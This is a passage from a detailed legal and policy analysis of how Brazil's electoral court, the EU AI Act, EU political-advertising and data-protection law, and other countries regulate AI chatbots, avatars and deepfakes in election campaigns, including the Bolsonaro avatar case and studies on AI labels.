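Resolution 23.755 also covers general chatbots. Companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank, recommend or prioritize candidates or parties, even when the user asks. The systems may not give opinions, suggest how to vote, or favor or disfavor anyone "directly or indirectly". Nunes Marques said the aim was to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' decisions.

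Boselli and colleagues welcomed this rule, which their organizations had proposed. They cite a 2025 survey in which 9.7 percent of Brazilians, and 13.3 percent of those aged 25 to 34, used chatbots as a source of information. They worry most that people get wrong answers privately and tailored to them, so nobody else can notice an error or unequal treatment of the parties.

That is a good argument for checking what chatbots tell people about the parties, but the ban targets recommendations. A chatbot may comply with the ban even if it describes a party's tax policy wrongly, as long as it recommends no one, but it breaks the ban if it accurately reports which party is closest to a voter's stated views. The court has therefore left many of the errors that mislead voters to other rules.

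The ban, read literally, might also apply to persona models. If a user asks ChatGPT to explain taxes as Lula would, the answer will argue for Lula's position, which could count as indirect favoring. A speech that a model drafts for a candidate's own staff could also count, although the same resolution lets campaigns use labeled AI-generated material. A judge would probably interpret the ban more narrowly.

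Companies were slow to comply. The news agency AFP tested chatbots in April 2026, as did the campaign group Ekō in August, and both found that they still recommended candidates. The new paragraph sets no penalty of its own, which probably slowed compliance. Companies also have to recognize indirect requests for a recommendation, such as a voter asking which candidate would do most for small farmers.

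### What platforms and defendants must do

Social networks and other online services share liability if they don't immediately take down AI-generated content that lacks a label or breaks one of the bans. Once they know the court has ordered a post removed, they must also remove copies of it without waiting for another order. Services that sell political promotion must give advertisers a field for declaring AI use, and candidates and parties must have a way to report violations.

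Services must also write a compliance plan, with deadlines and measurable indicators, that covers the ban on chatbot recommendations among other rules. Boselli and colleagues criticized the court for not making clear whether the plans would be public, and warned that secret ones could become a formality. In July, TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) partly addressed this by providing for public monitoring of the plans' content and results, except for details that could make the measures less secure or effective. Their other objection, which still stands, is that the resolution as they read it requires a plan only from services that sell political promotion, which would leave out a chatbot company that refuses political ads.

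Judges also gained the power to make defendants show how and at which stages they used AI, and that the information is true, if it would be excessively hard for the person complaining to prove digital manipulation. Boselli and colleagues fear that campaigns will use this power against genuine recordings. Someone who films a candidate on a phone may have no way to prove that no AI was involved, and a person who only shared the clip knows even less about its origin. Alberto Rollo, an electoral lawyer, told The Rio Times that the power was a positive step, but that even forensic analysis can't always identify manipulation with certainty.

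The reversed burden of proof works much better for a campaign chatbot than for a shared video, because the campaign can keep the chatbot's conversations and produce them if someone disputes a voter's screenshot.

### The avatar at the Liberal Party convention

The most prominent AI case of the election was a video speech at the Liberal Party's convention in São Paulo on July 25, 2026, where the party nominated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. A giant AI version of him addressed the crowd despite an order to stay silent (Stan, 2026, *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway*). It appeared to urge the audience "to open arms" for his son (Savarese, 2026, *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*).

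If Jair Bolsonaro approved the words, the avatar got his message around a court order; otherwise, the party invented an endorsement from the man whose support mattered most to its voters. His approval would make no difference under the deepfake ban, as Correio Braziliense (2026) noted. The conversation ban probably did not apply, because the avatar gave a speech and could not take questions.

Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) reported that Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court and Nunes Marques, by then president of the electoral court, quickly took opposing views of the video. An alliance of Lula's Workers' Party and two smaller parties asked the electoral court for an urgent order against the video, arguing that it was campaigning before the permitted date and that it broke the deepfake ban. By late August the judges still had no consensus, and one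 of them, André Mendonça, proposed a looser test for deepfakes, according to Borges's *André Mendonça propõe amenizar entendimento de deepfake* (2026).

On September 1 the court rejected the request by four votes to three. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) lists the majority as Nunes Marques, Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed the first two to the Supreme Court, which made the result easy to attack, although Lula had appointed Toffoli.

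The majority relied mainly on the setting. Estadão Conteúdo's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) reports that they did not consider the video electoral propaganda, and Savarese reports that they treated the convention as a private event before the candidacy was official. Parties stream their conventions, however, and the court held, by another vote of four to three, that streaming does not automatically turn an endorsement at a convention into early campaigning. Judges have to consider the content, language, audience and context. That approach is sensible for a real speech by a party member, but it also gives parties a way to launch a deepfake before the campaign and let supporters share the clips.

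### When content counts as a deepfake

The ruling also set a general test for deepfakes. AI-generated or manipulated content qualifies only if it is realistic enough to simulate a real record and its purpose is to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or *manifestação* of a person, whether living, dead or fictional. The ministers also decided, by five votes to two, that the deepfake ban applies only to electoral propaganda.

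The court had seemed stricter in an earlier judgment. On May 8, it unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a 2024 candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, over a post that used altered images and voices of foreign public figures who seemed to support him (TSE, 2026). The ministers held that the ban is "objective", so nobody needs to prove that a deepfake could mislead voters.

The two rulings can be reconciled. A flawless clip of a foreign president endorsing a Brazilian mayor looks like a real recording even if nobody believes it, so it would be illegal under both. The narrower September test helps satirists, mainly by allowing cartoons and crude animations that the 2024 wording, read literally, covered. Boselli and colleagues had described both readings in March and complained that the court was leaving the matter unsettled.

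It also reduces a contradiction in the rules. The resolution permits labelled avatars but bans synthetic audio and video of even a fictional person, so it apparently both allowed and prohibited an invented presenter with an invented voice. Coura, Liz and Gomes make a similar complaint in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, that the rules treat similar cases differently because AI can now generate from nothing what once required altering a real video. After September, a cartoon presenter is allowed, but it is still unclear whether a lifelike one is.

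Limiting the ban to electoral propaganda is harder to defend. Another article of the 2024 resolution applies the rules on AI content, including the deepfake ban, to political material published outside the campaign period, as far as they fit. The majority could rely on that qualification, but the article seems meant to stop campaigns from escaping the rules by starting early.

### What the definition does to text

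Brazil's deepfake ban still covers only audio and video, so an invented press release from a candidate is not a deepfake there, however convincing it is. Text is excluded even though the word *manifestação* in the new definition seems to include it, and even though a generated statement can look exactly like a real one and would easily pass the realism test.

Other rules apply to text instead:

| Rule | Generated text | Is a label enough? | Is the person's consent enough? |
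|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on simulated conversations | Yes, if a campaign's bot writes it | No | Probably not |
| Ban on deepfakes | No | No | No |
| Ban on fabricated content that spreads falsehoods | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| Ban around election day | Possibly | No | Not mentioned |

The ban on fabricated content covers campaign material in any form, but only if it spreads facts that are "notoriously untrue" or out of context and could damage the election. It would cover a fake statement that a candidate has withdrawn, but might not cover an invented promise to keep a local hospital open, because the candidate's real position may not be known.

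The conversation ban has therefore become more important since September. It applies even to unrealistic simulations, so a campaign can't avoid it by giving the candidate's chatbot a cartoon face or no face. It also covers plausible answers that would never count as notoriously untrue.

The ban is weakest against forwarded copies of a bot's answers. The rules on electoral propaganda exempt messages that individuals send privately or in closed groups to people who have agreed to receive them. Erick Beyruth, a researcher at PUC São Paulo, told The Rio Times that the text "creates the impression that these environments are also immune" to electoral rules. The exemption is for individuals, so it shouldn't cover a campaign that runs a bot on WhatsApp. But if a voter forwards the bot's answer to a family group, the exemption probably applies, and the label may be missing.

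South Korea also bans deepfakes, but only near elections. Since January 2024, it has been illegal to campaign with AI-generated sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality in the 90 days before an election, and offenders face up to seven years in prison. Outside that period, such material is allowed if it is labelled. The ban would now stop a candidate from doing what Yoon Suk-yeol did in his 2022 presidential campaign, which used an openly artificial "AI Yoon", with his consent, to answer voters' questions. The National Election Commission counted 388 violating posts before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025, though some of that increase may reflect a more thorough search. Like Brazil's deepfake ban, South Korea's does not cover text-only chatbots, and South Korea has no equivalent of Brazil's rule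 against simulated conversations.

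## European rules on disclosure and political advertising

Unlike Brazil, the European Union does not ban simulated conversations with candidates. A European party may offer voters a chatbot that speaks as its leader, provided they know it is a machine. The EU relies mainly on disclosure, under the AI Act of 2024 and a regulation on political advertising. Data protection law also requires accuracy about named people.

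### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act places some duties on providers and others on deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses one professionally. A party that has a chatbot built and runs it under the party's name is normally a provider, even if the underlying model comes from OpenAI.

Providers must design a chatbot so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, interpret that exception narrowly. It doesn't cover a bot open to the general public, because the audience includes children and people who know little about AI. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the bot must also say that it is AI whenever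 someone asks. The word "assistant" alone isn't sufficient disclosure, so the text that Wisconsin voters received from a self-described "virtual assistant" would probably have needed clearer wording in Europe.

A campaign does not need to give notice if a staff member properly reviews and sends each AI draft, but having someone who could step in is not enough. If the AI takes over only when a voter replies, as in many American text campaigns, the campaign would have to give notice by that point.

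Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect but voters don't see. The duty covers finished systems, including open-source ones, but not models released as components for others to build on. The downloadable *ParliaBench* models therefore probably fall outside it. It is less clear whether their public demonstration page does, because the research exemption covers only systems used solely for research.

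Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic synthetic images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. The European Commission's examples include a generated video in which someone who resembles a politician makes a speech, and a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the company's staff. The second example suggests that a label is needed even when the person depicted has approved the content.

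Satirists must also disclose deepfakes, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter rule applies only if the satire is evident. A work that both informs and entertains falls under the ordinary rule. Ken Paxton's ad showing James Talarico rewriting Genesis would be hard to classify, because it mocked Talarico while claiming to tell voters what he believed.

### When generated text needs a label

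The definition of a deepfake leaves out text, but Article 50 has a separate rule for it. Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include politics. They don't have to label it if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include fact-checking, so correcting the grammar alone doesn't qualify. The person or organization responsible should also publish contact details.

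A party can therefore post an AI-drafted statement without a label if a press officer has checked the substance. The exception is sensible because the party has adopted the words. Someone forging a party's statement could hardly use it, because a genuine check would show that the party never said the words, and an anonymous forger won't publish contact details.

However, the rule on text does not cover two of the most likely ways for a voter to encounter a false position. Text counts as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. The European Commission explicitly excludes a chatbot's news summary that only the person who requested it can see, and the same reasoning would exclude a campaign bot's answer to one voter.

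The Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the guidelines apply this exemption even to people who post deepfakes on social media. An unpaid activist who uses AI to invent a party statement and posts it would probably have no duty to label it, unless the activist was working on behalf of a campaign. Such posts can reach as many people as a professional's. But a rule that every private user must label AI text would be nearly impossible to enforce, and fraud and defamation laws still apply.

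### Which duties apply in December 2026

All of Article 50 now applies, but the much more demanding high-risk rules do not yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed them by 16 months for systems such as those meant to influence votes.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are talking to AI | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
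| Mark output so that software can detect it | Provider | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market by August |
| Label deepfakes and certain published text | Deployer | August 2, 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements | Mainly the provider | December 2, 2027 |

Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT.

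### Whether a party's answering bot is high-risk

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence an election or how people vote, and if voters are directly exposed to its output. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a chatbot that simulates political dialogue to win support for a candidate or policy. The classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies or advertises, so a chatbot can be high-risk even if it doesn't change anyone's vote.

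Most party bots used during a campaign would probably qualify, even if they only answer questions about the manifesto. The draft excludes neutral information about elections, such as an election authority's bot that tells people when and where to vote. A bot that explains a manifesto during a campaign is hardly neutral, because the party offers the manifesto to win votes. "AI Mark", the British MP's bot, probably would not qualify if it operated in the EU, because it wasn't part of an election campaign.

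A tool that drafts slogans for staff to review is not high-risk, since voters never deal with it directly. A voting advice application is high-risk if it uses AI to match voters with parties, but a fixed questionnaire with fixed scoring may not count as AI. The Dutch minister Heerma complained that no authority could act against tools like keus.nl, but the high-risk rules should change that.

The draft guidelines don't treat general chatbots as high-risk if they have sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could be high-risk. That might include the chatbots that readily gave voting advice in the Dutch authority's test. The organization wants the final guidelines, due by the end of 2026, to specify which safeguards are enough.

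The classification matters because providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 50 has no accuracy requirement, so a labelled party bot can misstate the party's pension policy without breaching the article. Because of the postponement, the high-risk rules will not yet apply during the French presidential election due in spring 2027. When they do start to apply, they will generally not cover bots already in service until the design of those bots changes significantly.

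### Who must be named in a political advertisement

The political advertising regulation, most of which has applied since October 10, 2025, comes closer to ensuring that voters know who is speaking. It requires ads to carry a label identifying the sponsor, meaning the person or organization on whose behalf the ad was prepared or distributed, and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. A fuller notice adds information such as the sponsor's contact details, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* reports.

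A party's chatbot that promotes its policies to one voter at a time would probably count as political advertising under EU rules. Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising* quotes the definition as covering the "delivery or dissemination of a message" for a political actor, whether for payment or "through in-house activities". Unlike the AI Act's rule on published text, this wording doesn't seem to require a large audience.

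Canada defines political advertising more narrowly. *Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy paper by Hause Lin for the research institute Mila, says that Canadian regulators treat an online message as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a placement cost. A persuasive chatbot on a party's own website can therefore escape the rule that ads must name whoever authorized them.

It is less clear how the European labelling duties would work in practice. They fall mainly on businesses that publish ads for others. A company that texts voters for a party would therefore have to name the party, but the duty is harder to assign when the party runs the bot on its own site. The regulation is also written for finished ads, each with its own label and notice, whereas a bot writes a new message each time. One label for the whole conversation would be the practical solution.

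Erikson notes that major online platforms responded to the regulation by refusing all political ads in the EU. This removes many synthetic ads along with ordinary ones, but it may also make chatbots and private messages more attractive to campaigns.

### Data protection and invented opinions

EU data protection law covers information about any identifiable living person, so a politician's public statements are personal data. Whoever is responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to keep it accurate. If a bot answering as a named MP falsely says the MP supports a tax increase, the MP could argue that the bot's operator has breached this duty and ask for a correction.

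Political opinions also get special protection. A company can often process them when the person has clearly made them public, as politicians routinely do. But that justification seems unavailable when a bot invents an opinion for an MP, because the MP never made it public.

No ruling has yet settled such a claim, but the Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two similar complaints. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the error. In March 2025 it complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Inaccuracy would often be harder to prove for a politician's position, which can be vague or change over time, than for the plain facts in these complaints.

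OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that such warnings are useful but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy. By the same reasoning, labelling a candidate's persona as AI would be useful but would not satisfy that duty. A satirist or journalist could still invoke freedom of expression, and clear fiction is not a factual claim about what the politician thinks.

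Parties don't have these rights, because the law protects only living people, so they have to use other laws. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok produced the false claim that Campact, a German campaign group, was funded by taxpayers. A party might obtain a similar order against a company whose chatbot generates false claims about it.

### Danish and British measures

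In July 2025 the Danish government published a draft law that would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice that they had not consented to, with an exception for parody and satire. It would cover a fake video of a politician giving a speech, but not a text bot that makes up a politician's opinions.

Since November 2023, the United Kingdom has generally required digital campaign material to carry an imprint with the name and address of its promoter and of anyone the promoter is acting for. The rule covers text as well as video, whether or not AI produced it. For unpaid material, the duty falls mainly on parties, candidates, elected politicians and registered campaigners, so a hobbyist's bot that speaks as a party might not need an imprint.

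British law also makes it an offence to publish a false statement about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election result, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds to believe it. This could apply to an invented expenses scandal, but usually not to an invented position on rents.

### One unofficial party bot under all the rules

Suppose a German software company opens a website where a chatbot answers as a national party. A banner at the top reads "You are talking to an AI." When a voter asks about housing, the bot answers, "We will freeze all rents for five years." The party has never proposed this and has nothing to do with the website.

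| Rule | Does it apply to this answer? | Does it reveal that the bot is unofficial? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | Yes, and the banner satisfies it | No |
| Machine-readable marking | Yes | No |
| Deepfake label | No, because the answer is only text | No |
| Label on published text | No, because only one voter sees it | No |
| High-risk requirements | From December 2027, if the bot is meant to influence votes | Not necessarily |
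| Political advertising | Only if someone designed the bot to influence an election or political process | Yes, by naming the sponsor |
| Data protection | No, because the answer concerns a party and not a person | No |

A company that only wants to provide information has to satisfy just the first two rules, and neither prevents voters from mistaking the answer for the party's own. The party's official bot would need the same kind of banner, so a voter who sees one can tell that software wrote the answer, but not whether the party chose the documents, checked the answers or even knew about the website. Some voters may trust the site more because the banner makes it look compliant.

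The European Commission recognizes this problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or managing correspondence. Its guidelines require an agent to disclose on whose behalf it acts. It is doubtful whether this covers a bot that only answers questions, and no such duty appears in Article 50 itself. The party could probably sue over the use of its name, which German civil law protects, but it would help voters sooner if the website stated that the bot is unofficial and that the party has not approved its answers.

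A link to the relevant manifesto passage, or a statement that the manifesto contains none, would also correct the false belief about rents.

### What labels do to belief and trust

Labeling a political message as AI-generated does little to make it less persuasive. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 percentage points. About 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on participants' opinions, their ratings of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

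Labels mattered more for news headlines. In a 2024 study, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested them on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect.

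The two results are compatible, because readers can judge an argument on its merits but often have to take a headline on trust. A bot's claim about a party's position is more like a headline, so an AI label would probably make some voters doubt it, even when it is correct. That is a drawback for a party whose bot is accurate.

The AI did not speak for a party in either experiment. In Kim and colleagues' study, where chatbots posed as party supporters, participants drew conclusions about the party even though they knew they were talking to AI.

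Naming a speaker can also change how people judge identical words. Earlier experiments with human participants found that voters often support or reject the same policy depending on which party appears to back it. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar effect by using a language model to simulate readers of 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Naming either Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo as the author lowered the simulated readers' support by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, and naming Santiago Abascal lowered it by 0.19. These results are evidence about the model and only hint at how voters would react. A better test would show people the same party bot with an AI label, an "unofficial" label, both or neither, and ask them what the party's policy is.

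Lin proposes that persuasive political chatbots in Canada permanently display that they are AI and who sponsors them, even between elections. During campaign periods, sponsors would also have to keep a written record of what the bot may promote and what it must not claim, and give it to election officials on request. Officials could then check whether a false promise came from the sponsor's instructions or from the model, which the labels would not show.
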